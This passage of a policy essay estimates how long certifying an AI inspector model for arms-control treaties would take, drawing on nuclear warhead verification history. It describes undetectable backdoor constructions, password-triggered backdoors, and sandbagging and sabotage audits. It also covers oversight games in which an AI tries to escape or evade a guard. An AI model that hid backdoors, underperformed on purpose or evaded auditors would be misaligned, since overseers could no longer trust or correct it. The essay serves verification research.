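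Modules that both sides already trust could go straight into a new machine, which could save a lot of time. Polack and colleagues write that treaty negotiations don't last long enough for engineers to develop a specialised system from scratch. They have some evidence from two Sandia devices built around 2000, which took different measurements but shared a trusted processor, reducing design costs and allowing common authentication procedures. In 2020 the full architecture was still a plan, and Polack and colleagues had yet to build and test the prototypes that would show whether its benefits were real.

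### An experiment to expose hidden switches

In *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems*, Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tried a way to find the switches that ordinary tests miss. Before handing over a device, inspectors run it through a secret sequence of random settings, some deliberately abnormal, and record the results. When they get it back, they repeat the sequence. Radiation readings vary by chance, so the inspectors use a statistical test and raise an alarm if the two sets of results differ by more than chance would explain.

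Vavrek and colleagues used a gamma-ray detector, a small radioactive source and an ordinary small computer. They altered the software in two ways and ran a sequence of 100 measurements for each. The first alteration falsified readings only during a chosen hour, and set off an alarm in 38 measurements. The second responded to unusual readings, and set off an alarm in 70. The unaltered system raised no alarms in the first experiment and one apparent false alarm in the second, which used a higher threshold.

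This worked well against two fairly simple tricks. But Vavrek and colleagues point out that a switch that responded only to weapons material would have stayed off throughout the tests, because their test source was caesium. They also doubt that the method would help much with information barriers, which typically output only one to six bits and so give inspectors little to compare. A host would also be unlikely to allow a general-purpose computer near a warhead.

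### The Trilateral Initiative, 1996 to 2002

The three parties launched the Trilateral Initiative in 1996 so that the IAEA could monitor plutonium and uranium from dismantled weapons. According to Shea's 2001 report, they found that every existing measurement method could reveal weapon secrets if inspectors saw the raw data, so they turned to information barriers. By late 2001 their model agreement was in its ninth draft, and they were concluding contracts for the first measuring system.

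According to Shea's later account, Russia and the United States were about to accept the model agreement in November 2001, but the new Bush and Putin administrations halted the work. On 16 September 2002 the three parties declared in a joint statement, quoted by the Acronym Institute, that the working group had fulfilled its task. In its final report, the group said it had found no technical problem that would prevent the IAEA from doing the job. That conclusion seems generous, since Mayhew records that the parties were still debating how to authenticate the equipment when the initiative ended.

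American and Russian scientists continued without the IAEA and demonstrated the AVNG to a joint audience in Sarov in June 2009, nearly 13 years after the initiative began. Mayhew reports that further demonstrations in 2010 satisfied Russian security officials, who were responsible for the host's side of the problem. The IAEA never authenticated the machine, which it would have to do before using it.

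### The UK-Norway Initiative, from 2007

Britain offered to work with other countries on verification in 2005, made contact with Norway in 2006, and began joint research in 2007, according to the UK-Norway Initiative (2012). Norway has no nuclear weapons, and the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons bars Britain from helping it acquire them. The partners therefore had to design a device together without discussing how weapons work.

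Their information barrier checks only whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 is above an agreed threshold. Until 2010 they had tested only parts of the analysis, on substitute materials. They measured real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in autumn 2012, improved the device's accuracy, and tested it again on standard samples in 2014. They also wrote its software in both a high-level language and assembly code to find out which version was easier to authenticate.

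After eight years, *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) still described the device as a research tool that would be challenging to deploy. The device worked in a laboratory, but the partners were considering how to interpret its results on an unknown object in the field.

In a 2010 exercise, Norwegian inspectors visited a British nuclear weapons site that played the part of a fictional country's weapons laboratory. For security reasons, their hosts would not provide plans of the building or discuss how the containers were made. The inspectors couldn't rule out that the host might fool a radiation detector there, and they left without a suitable inspection strategy. An inspector model could have the same problem, because a correct "pass" means little if the host has given it a harmless AI system to test and kept the dangerous one elsewhere.

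### Whether any of these devices reached a treaty

Polack and colleagues wrote in 2020 that only one kind of radiation detector, Sandia's neutron counter, had ever been used under a treaty limiting nuclear weapons. No treaty had yet allowed inspectors to measure an object to confirm that it was a warhead. In 2024, Vavrek and colleagues still called authentication an open problem.

These histories are a poor guide to how long approval would take if two governments urgently wanted a device, since neither programme had a signed treaty that required its device. They do show that a device can pass the host's security check while authentication remains unfinished, and that building a device to answer one or three yes-or-no questions about plutonium can take five years or more.

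### How far the comparison holds for an AI inspector

The barrier itself should transfer well. An inspector model's answer could pass through a simple output device that both sides understand and that can display only "pass" or "fail". The host could then limit what the model reveals without understanding how the model works, although it would still have to block less obvious leaks, such as the time the model takes to answer. The parties might keep an approved container and replace only the model inside it.

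Authentication transfers badly to AI inspector models. MacArthur and colleagues would ban every "black box", meaning any part of the design that the other side doesn't fully understand. An inspector model with billions of parameters is a black box even to the people who trained it. If an operating system was too complex to authenticate in 2001, a neural network is much harder, because nobody can read it line by line.

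In *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems*, Brotz distinguishes two ways to check software. An exact comparison checks whether it matches a trusted copy bit for bit. A functional comparison checks that it does everything on an agreed list and nothing else. The parties can easily make an exact comparison of an inspector model by comparing fingerprints of the weights. But somebody has to establish that the first copy deserves trust, which requires a functional comparison. Brotz says the tools for this are often still being researched or don't exist, even for circuits and conventional software.

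AI systems also change much faster than warheads. The delay in finishing the AVNG did not make it less useful, but an inspector model that took 13 years to build would face systems unlike any its designers had tested it on.

Software has large advantages. Both sides can check a model's fingerprint immediately before an inspection, which should settle most of the argument over who handles it last, though they would still argue over who last handles the computer it runs on. They also don't need to build ten models and choose between them, because every copy is identical.

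Test material is also easier to share for AI systems than for warheads. Researchers could train an AI system with a hidden dangerous ability and send copies to both capitals, whereas plutonium samples have to stay in a guarded building. Brotz suggests having one organisation secretly modify designs while another tries to spot the changes, which gives a measured error rate. States could run more of these tests with AI systems than any laboratory could with plutonium.

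But identical copies share the same faults. If a state had planted a hidden switch in the weights during training, every copy would contain it, and the inspectors could take apart any number of them without finding a difference. Joint training might make a switch harder to plant, much as joint design does for detectors. More tests would help only if one of them set off the switch. A model that had learned to pass one developer's systems could behave perfectly in a million tests that didn't include them, just as a switch keyed to plutonium would have stayed off in front of caesium. The search for such a switch would probably account for much of the certification lag.

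## Negotiating, testing and certifying an inspector model, step by step

With treaty hardware, the formal examination was usually short, and design, bargaining and redesign took most of the time. An inspector model would probably need the same kinds of work, in roughly this order:

1. Agree what counts as a violation and how often the inspector may be wrong.
2. Choose who trains the inspector, and on what.
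3. Prepare a computer that both sides trust.
4. Freeze the model.
5. Test its accuracy.
6. Authenticate it.
7. Carry out the host security check.
8. Approve it.

The parties can finish the first three steps before they freeze anything. These steps delay the first inspection, but they don't make the inspector any older when it starts work. Every week after the freeze adds to the certification lag.

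### Agreeing on violations and error rates

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a rule that states might want to check compliance with. Developers would have to test each new frontier model for how much it widens access to weapons of mass destruction, and deal with any unmanageable risk before deploying the model on a large scale. Negotiators would still have to agree on which tests to use and which results indicate an unmanageable risk.

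The parties could choose a narrow rule, which an inspector can apply consistently, or a broad one closer to what they fear. Scher and Thiergart point out that a ban on all cybersecurity content would be easier to enforce than a ban on content used for attacks. But banning all of it would also stop a lot of defensive work. Baker and colleagues warn that even if an inspector can check a rule, somebody has to work out separately whether following it reduces the danger. They add that an agreement could treat refusing to cooperate with verification as a violation in itself.

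The parties also have to agree on how often the inspector may miss a violation or raise a false alarm about a system that keeps the rules. The acceptable miss rate depends on how many chances the inspector gets to catch a violation. Scher and Thiergart discuss a filter that monitors everything a deployed model reads and writes. They think the filter could miss a lot and still be useful, because a serious violation would probably take many queries and the filter has to catch only one.

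If the filter catches one forbidden query in five and a violator makes 20, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99%. This assumes that the filter's chance of catching each query is independent of the others. A violator who finds a wording that gets past the filter can reuse it every time, which makes the chance of catching any of the 20 queries little higher than the chance of catching a single one.

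An inspector that examines each new system once, before release, needs a much lower miss rate. At a given level of ability, a stricter inspector also raises more false alarms. If it wrongly fails 2% of honest systems and a country submits 50 honest systems a year, there is a 64% chance of at least one false accusation in any given year. The parties would therefore want a way to recheck the inspector's findings. For flagged queries, Scher and Thiergart suggest a multinational committee working on computers with no outside connection, though they expect that reviewing the material without leaking secrets will be hard.

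We can only guess how long this bargaining would take. The Trilateral Initiative's model agreement was in its ninth draft after about five years, and the material it covered, plutonium, did not change during the talks as AI models would.

### Choosing who trains the inspector, and on what

Asking one country's leading developer to train the inspector is the quickest way to get a strong one, but the other country would then have to trust a model from its rival, which is the problem the inspector was supposed to solve.

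An existing open model avoids some of this, since both sides have had time to study it. But it probably starts further behind the frontier, its original developer could have hidden something in it, and anyone can practise fooling it.

Joint training lets both sides see the whole process, but it also carries risks. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) warn that a rival working on a joint project might learn how to build stronger models, pick up national secrets or sabotage the work. They judge research on verification methods to be one of the less risky areas, and shared infrastructure and evaluations to be harder. A joint inspector would involve all three, because it is a verification tool that runs evaluations on shared computers. Joint projects can also be slow. Bucknall and colleagues note that ITER, a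 fusion project that rival powers are building together, is nine years behind schedule.

Each side could also train its own inspector and run both on every system, but disagreements between the inspectors would be difficult to resolve. If one "fail" is enough to reject a system, B's inspector can block anything A builds. If both inspectors must fail a system to reject it, A's inspector can clear anything A builds.

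Whoever trains the inspector needs examples of what it should find. The most realistic examples would be AI systems that hide real knowledge of, say, biological weapons. Bucknall and colleagues warn that evaluations of this kind involve sensitive security information that could leak to a partner. The parties could instead train practice systems to hide harmless knowledge, such as facts about an invented chemical. They could share those systems freely, but nobody would know how well the inspector's skill carried over to systems that hide dangerous knowledge.

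In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart judged, with low confidence, that AI that can review secret data and report only a result would take one to four years to design and implement. They assumed political will on the scale of the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, and called their assumptions very optimistic. Nobody has made such a commitment in the two years since their estimate, so it would be a mistake to subtract those years from it.

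### Preparing a computer that both sides trust

The inspector and the system it examines have to run on a computer that neither side can secretly control. Scher and Thiergart consider several ways to get one.

| Option | Scher and Thiergart's estimate | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected zones in AI chips | 1 to 4 years | Basic versions already exist | They may not withstand an attack by a state |
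| Secure processor in a tamper-proof case, added to existing chips | 1 to 3 years | The processor can be much slower than an AI chip | There is little precedent for a fast processor that rivals both trust |
| New AI chips with stronger security | 2 to 5 years | The protection is part of the chip | Factories have to produce a new design |
| Mutually trusted data centre | 1 to 6 years | Guards, resident staff and limits on outgoing data can make up for weak chips | It may take years of collaboration |

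The estimate for new chips includes the time it takes for them to make up a large share of the world's computing power. An inspector might need only one cluster, so this option could be faster than the table's estimate. It would still require a chip design that both countries accept.

The supply chain is a large part of the problem. Scher and Thiergart write that in a mutually trusted data centre, both sides need confidence that none of the companies that supplied its parts, such as Nvidia, TSMC, Micron and Intel, slipped in a weakness. Baker and colleagues list several related unsolved tasks, including how to check a scanned chip against its published design and how to build small clusters that both sides can physically secure. They think a state could probably get around checks that depend on chips or attached devices until researchers make substantial progress on such tasks.

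The computer's location also matters. If it is in a neutral country, developers have to send their most valuable systems abroad, and it is hard to confirm that they sent the right ones. If it is in the host's own building, the systems stay at home, but the host could tamper with the computer between inspectors' visits.

This preparation is slow, but the parties can reuse the result. A computer approved for the first inspector model could also run later models that fit on it.

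### Freezing the model

Freezing the model takes minutes, but the parties have to decide what to freeze besides the weights. Scher and Thiergart propose fingerprinting the code that runs a model as well. The instructions, tools and settings also need to be fingerprinted, because the same weights can behave very differently with longer instructions or more time to reason.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes present-day evaluations in which developers updated the model partway through, which made the earlier results invalid, or switched to a weaker version without notice when their servers were busy.

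The timing of the freeze matters more than the procedure. The parties should freeze the model as late as they can, once the rules, the trusted computer and the test cases are all ready. If they freeze it while the computer is still two years away, they add two years to the certification lag without gaining anything.

### Testing its accuracy

The parties can now measure how often the inspector is wrong. One side hides dangerous abilities in sample AI systems, mixes these systems with harmless ones, and counts how many the inspector catches.

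The number of samples depends on the error rate they agreed. Suppose the inspector may miss at most a fraction *m* of violations. If its true miss rate were *m*, the chance of catching all *n* hidden abilities in a row would be (1 − *m*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the miss rate is below *m*, the parties need this chance to be 5% or less:

| Highest acceptable miss rate | Violations the inspector must catch without a miss |
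|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If each trial takes a day and the parties can run ten at once, 299 trials take about a month. Making 299 convincing samples would take much longer, but the parties can do that before freezing the model.

The arithmetic works only if the samples resemble real violations, which nobody can guarantee. A developer trying to cheat will look for a method the testers didn't think of. Brundage and colleagues observe that the worst behaviour found in an evaluation is only a lower limit on how badly a system could behave. The same should apply to an inspector, so its real miss rate could be well above the measured one.

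Scher and Thiergart estimate that it will take one to five years to develop better evaluation science, and one to five years to develop ways to show that a tested system was not deliberately underperforming. They think showing this may be impossible for sufficiently advanced AI. An inspector model could therefore pass every agreed test and still fall short of what the parties need.

### How long outside testers get now

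Nobody has timed a certification like this. The closest evidence is how long outsiders get to test frontier models. Brundage and colleagues report that this testing rarely lasts more than a few weeks and often lasts only days, whereas certification in aviation and nuclear safety takes months.

Brundage and colleagues name the UK's AI Security Institute, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the non-profits METR and Apollo Research as testers that get more access than others. Even so, they had seen no outside test that used more than queries to the models, some private documents and company assurances, versions with fewer safeguards, the models' written reasoning and one staff interview. Testers also lose time to software bugs and strict limits on the number of queries.

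European rules have made outside testing more of a duty. AI companies can sign the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission says the code's safety chapter matters only to the few providers of the most advanced models. This chapter requires companies to have independent outsiders evaluate their models, unless they can show that a model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies or they can't find a qualified evaluator. A rival state would be unlikely to accept the second exemption.

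Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies, which better show what a suspicious examiner would need. The dates are their January 2026 estimates, and the last two assume that significant investment begins soon.

| Level | Duration | What it can still miss | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | A few weeks to a few months | Any deliberate concealment | Already feasible |
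| Moderate | Months at least | Sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| High | Several years | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Possibly early 2027 |
| Very high | Continuous | Completely new ways to cheat | Possibly late 2027 |

Today's tests are at or below the lowest level. Brundage and colleagues think that checking an agreement between the United States and China may ultimately require the highest level, which they call "treaty-grade". The top levels take a long time mostly because they involve continuously monitoring a company that keeps changing. Examining a frozen inspector model wouldn't have to take years, because the model doesn't change.

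Certification would still probably take longer than a few weeks. An auditor at the lowest level takes most of what a company says at face value, but a rival state would have to assume that the other side might be lying, so it would have to repeat the other side's tests instead of relying on the results. Some of its own tests would be secret, so only people with security clearance could run them. If the two sides got different results, they would have to find out why without showing each other how they tested.

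Access would be easier if both states held the weights, since neither would face query limits or unannounced changes. Money shouldn't be a problem either. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that a lowest-level audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and that the highest levels cost several million dollars a year, which is very little for a government. More money would buy more experts and computers, but it wouldn't do much to help the two governments settle a disagreement faster.

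### Authentication and the hidden backdoor

Matching fingerprints can't rule out a backdoor, which is the AI version of the hidden switch that worried the designers of warhead detectors. Scher and Thiergart mention that a model could be trained to ignore its rules when it receives a password. A state could build this backdoor into the inspector and then put the password in any system it wanted the inspector to approve.

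Joint development doesn't remove this risk. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a rival could covertly insert "verification backdoors" into a jointly built tool to fake compliance. They suggest developing such tools in the open and paying large rewards to anyone who finds a flaw. This would help less with model weights than with ordinary code, because outsiders could query the model for years without finding a backdoor's trigger.

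There is also a mathematical reason to expect trouble. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that some backdoors are practically impossible to find. One of their constructions uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. It works like this:

1. The developer trains a normal model and adds a part that looks for a valid signature in the fine details of each input.
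2. If there is no valid signature, the model answers normally.
3. If there is one, the model gives whatever answer the developer chose.

A tester who can only send inputs and read answers would have to forge a signature to see any difference. With modern signatures, this would take an impossible amount of computing, so more tests wouldn't help. But someone who examined the inside of the model might notice the added part.

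Their other construction works despite this. It applies to simple models that start from a layer of random numbers, which the developer replaces with rigged ones. Without the key, even a tester with the full model and all its training data has no efficient way to tell the difference, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

An inspector would be far more complicated than these models, and the proof that a backdoor can be hidden from a tester who can see inside doesn't cover a large language model trained in the usual way. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea, and its method for neural networks requires the developer to scramble the finished model so that nobody can follow how it works. Parties to an agreement could refuse a scrambled model.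 But the lack of a proof for ordinary models is weak reassurance, because their weights are already very hard to interpret.

Later work also offers some hope. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that it is sometimes possible to remove a backdoor without detecting it. The method works when the correct answers follow certain fairly simple mathematical patterns. It's doubtful that the answers to "does this AI system hide a dangerous ability?" follow such patterns.

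The parties can do more by controlling how the inspector is made. The rigged-numbers trick depends on one side choosing the random numbers, so they could choose them together. Each would pick a secret number, send the other a fingerprint of it, and then reveal the number. They would combine the two numbers to set the inspector's starting weights, so neither side could steer the result. Scher and Thiergart think developers could start training from provably random weights within a year, though their purpose is to stop developers from disguising one large training run as several small ones.

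The parties could also keep a complete record of the training and repeat randomly chosen parts of it on a trusted computer. Scher and Thiergart estimate one to five years for this technique, and say it could confirm nearly every property of a training run, including the data. It would expose a developer who secretly swapped the weights halfway through, but not a trigger hidden in training data that both sides had approved, so someone would also have to search the data.

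After all this, the parties would know that they hold identical weights, that the weights came from the agreed process, and how often the model was wrong on their samples. They still couldn't prove that the model has no backdoor, so they could keep searching for one indefinitely. The two governments would have to decide in advance how much searching is enough, because otherwise a party that wants to delay could always ask for another month.

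### The host security check and final approval

The host's security check could be much shorter. If the only permitted output is "pass" or "fail", each inspection can reveal at most one bit through that output. Fifty inspections could therefore leak at most 50 bits this way, compared with the billions of numbers in a frontier model. The host would spend most of its time checking the container for hidden transmitters and for leaks through timing or power use.

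A "fail" complicates this, because the other side will want to know why, and any explanation reveals more than one bit. The host will probably insist on agreeing on what form explanations will take before it approves anything.

The host's safety check also conflicts with the inspector's job, because studying the weights teaches the host how to fool the model. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a country monitoring its rival's AI traffic should hide the workings of its filter and let the rival confirm only that the filter can send out very little. An inspector could work the same way, with the host checking the container but not the model. But both sides would need the weights to authenticate a shared inspector.

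Approval is then a political decision. For finished treaty equipment, this stage, or a similar one, took from a month to several years. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings state their assumptions and lapse when those assumptions no longer hold. An inspector model's certificate could do the same, for instance by listing the kinds of AI system it covers.

### Certification tests wear out too

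The tests used to certify an inspector also become outdated. One cause is saturation, which happens when the strongest models get nearly everything right and the test can no longer show which of them is stronger. The sample systems in the test also come from a particular year, so a perfect score on samples from 2026 is weak evidence that the inspector can assess systems from 2028. The parties would need to build harder samples for each new inspector to tell whether it was better than the old one.

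A test can also lose its value when its answers leak. SWE-bench Verified measures how well models fix real software bugs. In February 2026 OpenAI said the benchmark no longer worked as a measure of coding ability, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. Leading models had seen some of the problems during training. OpenAI also audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. If the parties found faults on this scale in a certification test after approving an inspector, they would have to reopen the whole decision.

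Leaked test samples would damage an inspector more than saturation would, because a state that knows the samples can train its own systems to look different from them. Evaluators already face a similar risk, as Brundage and colleagues report that AI companies often won't promise not to train on the questions evaluators send them. Each state could keep part of the test secret and use it only on the sealed computer. But once the other side has seen that part, it can't be reused, and proving a 1% miss rate again would take another 299 samples.

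### Three schedules

The following schedules put these steps together. They are estimates for the first inspector, and most of the individual figures are judgements.

| Step | Before or after freezing | Fast | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree violations and error rates | Before | 6 months | 18 months | 3 years |
| Train the inspector | Before | 1 year | 2 years | 4 years |
| Prepare a trusted computer | Before | 1 year | 3 years | 6 years |
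| Freeze the model | Start of the lag | 1 day | 1 day | 1 day |
| Test its accuracy | After | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months |
| Authenticate it | After | 2 months | 6 months | 1 year |
| Host security check | After | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months |
| Approve it | After | 1 month | 3 months | 1 year |
| **Certification lag** | | **3 months** | **1 year** | **3 years** |
| **From first talks to first inspection** | | **15 months** | **4 years** | **9 years** |

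The first three steps overlap in every schedule, so the freezing date depends on the trusted computer, which takes longest. In the fast schedule, the parties run all three checks at the same time. In the middle one, they test accuracy first and then run the other two checks together. In the slow one, they run the checks one after another.

The training and hardware times come from Scher and Thiergart's ranges, so they depend on the same optimistic assumptions. A month of accuracy testing is close to the longest that outside testers usually get today. The fast approval time matches the 30 days that chemical weapons inspectors wait to use a new product of an approved type. The middle approval time is close to the two or three months it took to settle the dispute over the X-ray machine at Votkinsk. The slow lag of three years is about how long the IAEA's fuel scanner took after it first worked,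 including a redesign.

The middle schedule seems the most reasonable to plan around. The fast one requires two rivals to stop searching for backdoors after two months, which they might do in an emergency or with a model they already knew well. The slow one is plausible if either government is in no hurry.

None of the schedules allows for a failed check. If testers found a serious fault in the eighth month of the middle schedule, the developers would have to retrain the model, and under a strict fingerprint rule the new version would have to restart the schedule. The replacement would be no older at its first inspection, because its lag would be counted from its own freezing date. But the two states would go at least another eight months without an inspector, and they would be under a lot of pressure to approve the faulty one.

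## How far behind the frontier an inspector can fall before it misses violations

An inspector model stays useful for some time after it falls behind the frontier, because checking work is often easier than doing it. For example, finding the two prime factors of a very large number can be beyond any computer, but a laptop can instantly check a proposed answer.

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models answer about 4,400 questions in mathematics, general knowledge and logic, and then had the same models judge the answers. On questions of medium difficulty, checking improved steadily with the checker's ability, but on easy questions more capable checkers did no better. Mistakes by strong models were also harder to catch than mistakes by weak ones. A frozen inspector would therefore miss a larger share of mistakes as the models it inspects improved,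 because those mistakes would get subtler.

How much harm a capability gap does therefore depends on the inspector's task.

### Games between overseers and stronger systems

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied the gap directly. They treated oversight as a contest between a Guard, which tries to catch misbehaviour, and a Houdini, which tries to get away with it. They rated both sides with Elo, the system chess players use. If the Guard's rating is *A* and the Houdini's is *B*, the Guard's chance of winning is

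1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*B* − *A*) ÷ 400))

The Guard wins half of its games when the ratings are equal, 24% when it is 200 points behind, and 9% when it is 400 points behind.

Each model also had a rating for general ability, taken from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. Engels and colleagues expected general ability to affect performance in each game in three phases. Below a certain level a model can't play at all, above it performance improves steadily with ability, and eventually the game becomes so easy that more ability adds nothing. Results from a simple counting game roughly matched this pattern. A frozen inspector would stay equally effective on a task where both sides had reached the last phase, just as two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw.

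They then ran four games that resemble oversight more closely. The last column gives the Guard's estimated success when the Houdini is 400 points ahead in general ability.

| Game | The Guard's job | Which side gained from general ability | Guard's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers work out which player is secretly against them | Both, the Guards more | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | The judge only | 51.7% |
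| Backdoor Code | Spot a program with a hidden fault | Mostly the Houdini | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | Mostly the Guard | 9.4% |

These results look bad for a weak overseer, since even the Debate figure is only slightly above 50%. They are also the best case on the fitted curves, because they let the Guard work in stages. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still, and every stage has to succeed. A treaty using this method would have to certify every model in the chain.

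But the 400-point figures are extrapolations, because the weakest model in the study, a three-billion-parameter version of Llama, was only 274 points below the strongest, a version of GPT-4o from early 2025. The Backdoor Code figure also includes games the Guard won by default because the Houdini failed to produce a working backdoor, so it is not a detection rate. Stronger Houdinis produced more working backdoors, but each backdoor was no more likely to escape notice. A treaty inspector's miss rate counts only real violations, and by that measure the Guards did not clearly do worse against stronger Houdinis.

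The fitted curves are more useful for showing how an inspector might age. Suppose a Guard of general ability *x* has a game rating of *a* + *ux*, and a Houdini that is *d* points more able has a rating of *b* + *v*(*x* + *d*). The Houdini's lead in the game is then

(*b* − *a*) + (*v* − *u*)*x* + *vd*

For a frozen inspector, *x* is fixed and only *d* grows, so how fast it ages depends on *v*, the benefit that the inspected side gets from extra ability. In Debate and Wargames, *v* was close to zero, so a frozen Guard would have performed almost as well as the Houdinis improved. The low score in Wargames is probably due more to the difficulty of the game for a weak Guard than to the gap in ability. In Backdoor Code, *v* was large and *u* was small, so a frozen Guard would age quickly and a newer one would help only a little.

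### Checkers of different strength on the same work

A negotiator would want to know how detection changes from one generation of inspector to the next. Tests of how well AI models find errors in mathematics are a rough substitute. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 200 answers by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent olympiad-level problems. Human experts marked all 1,860 steps and found 780 faulty. Then 29 AI models marked the same steps.

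Pandit and colleagues published two combined scores for each model. The table's separate rates for accepting correct steps and rejecting faulty ones are calculated from those scores, assuming that every model was better at accepting correct steps.

| Checker | Faulty steps caught | Correct steps wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 6% |
| o3 | 62% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 3% |
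| GPT-4.1 | 14% | 2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 2% |

Pandit and colleagues found that the weak checkers marked nearly every step as correct, so they raised few false alarms but missed most of the faults. An outdated inspector that behaved this way would pass almost everything, and the parties might take those passes as evidence of compliance.

Age is also a poor guide to ability. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and o3 in the same week of April 2025, yet o3, a reasoning model that works through a problem at length before answering, caught more than four times as many faults as GPT-4.1. Parties that set an expiry date by age alone would miss differences of this size.

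Written proofs are a gentle test, however. The faults were honest mistakes, and a proof doesn't change its behaviour when somebody checks it.

### AI agents that audit other models

Several teams have tried something closer to an inspection by giving a model a secret trait and asking an auditor to find it. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours and trained not to admit to it. Their auditor, an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses per examination.

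The auditor identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone and in 58.0% with the best tool. Its success also depended heavily on how the target had learned the behaviour. Averaged across tools, the auditor succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of targets and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points.

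The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, was almost certainly more capable than its main targets, which were versions of an older model, Llama 3.3 70B. An inspector can therefore have a high miss rate even when it is as capable as the model it inspects, or more so. Sheshadri and colleagues used the same auditor model throughout, so their results don't show how much a newer one would improve detection.

The auditor did best on traits that appeared in almost every reply, such as flattery. Sheshadri and colleagues explain that it often failed on traits that appear only in particular circumstances, such as a bias towards Russia's interests on policy questions, because it never saw them.

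Auditing is much easier when the auditor knows what to look for. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, one agent received a description of a behaviour and built a test for it. In 88% of runs, the test separated models that had the behaviour from models that didn't. Another agent had to find a model's hidden goal without a description of it, and succeeded in only 13% of individual attempts.

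Detecting a hidden ability may be harder still. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave a team of human experts five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on certain tests. After 160 hours, the experts had classified only one model correctly, missing one of the two underperformers and wrongly flagging the other three models. After another 80 hours, with permission to retrain the models, they had two of the five correct, slightly worse than guessing.

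Five models and one team are too few to give a reliable error rate, as Taylor and colleagues acknowledge. In their experiment, training an underperforming model on a single correct example restored its full ability every time. It sometimes improved honest models as well, which made it unreliable for catching deception. This suggests that an inspector would do better to test what a system can do *after* such training than to ask whether anyone has hidden anything, and a treaty could set its limit on that basis. However, the examples in the experiment came from a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1. An inspector that has fallen behind might have no stronger model to supply examples, and would need human experts to write them.

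### Five inspection tasks, from least to most sensitive

Falling behind the frontier is least risky when the inspector only has to compare a log with a declaration, for example to check whether a developer used more computing power than it reported. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested nine language models as monitors on a similar comparison. They did little better than chance, and the experiment found no detectable advantage for more capable models, although a sample of nine can reveal only a large effect. Once the instructions specified exactly what to compare, the models' scores rose to 99.7% and 100%. A 20-line program did as well as is theoretically possible. For this kind of job, the parties should worry more about the wording of the instructions than the age of the inspector, and they may not need an AI model at all.

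The ranking below is a judgement based on these experiments.

| Task | Sensitivity to the gap | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Compare a log with a declaration | Very low | Near-perfect scores with exact instructions (*The Oversight Gap*) |
| Test for a behaviour named in advance | Low | 88% of runs succeeded (Anthropic) |
| Check a developer's technical argument or code | Medium to high | 10% to 79% of faults caught, depending on the checker (Pandit and colleagues) |
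| Search for a harmful behaviour nobody has named | High | 35.5% to 58.0% of runs succeeded (Sheshadri and colleagues) |
| Judge whether a system is hiding an ability | Very high | One, then two, of five models classified correctly (Taylor and colleagues) |

The bottom two places are the least certain because the experiments show that these tasks are hard, but not how quickly an auditor gets worse at them as it falls behind. They rank last because the inspected system can respond to the inspection. A more capable system may be better at recognising a test and adjusting its behaviour, whereas a log stays the same however capable the system that produced it.

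### Making up for part of a gap

An inspector's detection rate depends on both the model's weights and how the parties use the model. They can give it more computing time, run it repeatedly or add human experts.

Repeated runs have the clearest support. Anthropic ran many copies of its investigating agent in parallel, pooled their findings, and raised its success rate from 13% to 42%, though about four independent attempts would reach the same rate if somebody could always recognise the right answer. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the hundredth run adds much less than the second. Repetition can also multiply false alarms. If each run wrongly fails 2% of honest systems and a single fail is enough to reject a system, ten independent runs would wrongly reject 18% of them.

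Human experts can help a lot when the evidence is there to find. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's own audit on three models trained to sabotage the company and two harmless ones. The automated auditor exposed only one of the three saboteurs, but a human researcher who read its most suspicious transcripts classified all five models correctly within two hours. The automated auditor had usually flagged the incriminating transcripts individually, but its overall summary missed them among thousands of others. However, the saboteurs had not been trained to hide their sabotage, and the experts in Taylor and colleagues' experiment did badly against models built to fool them.

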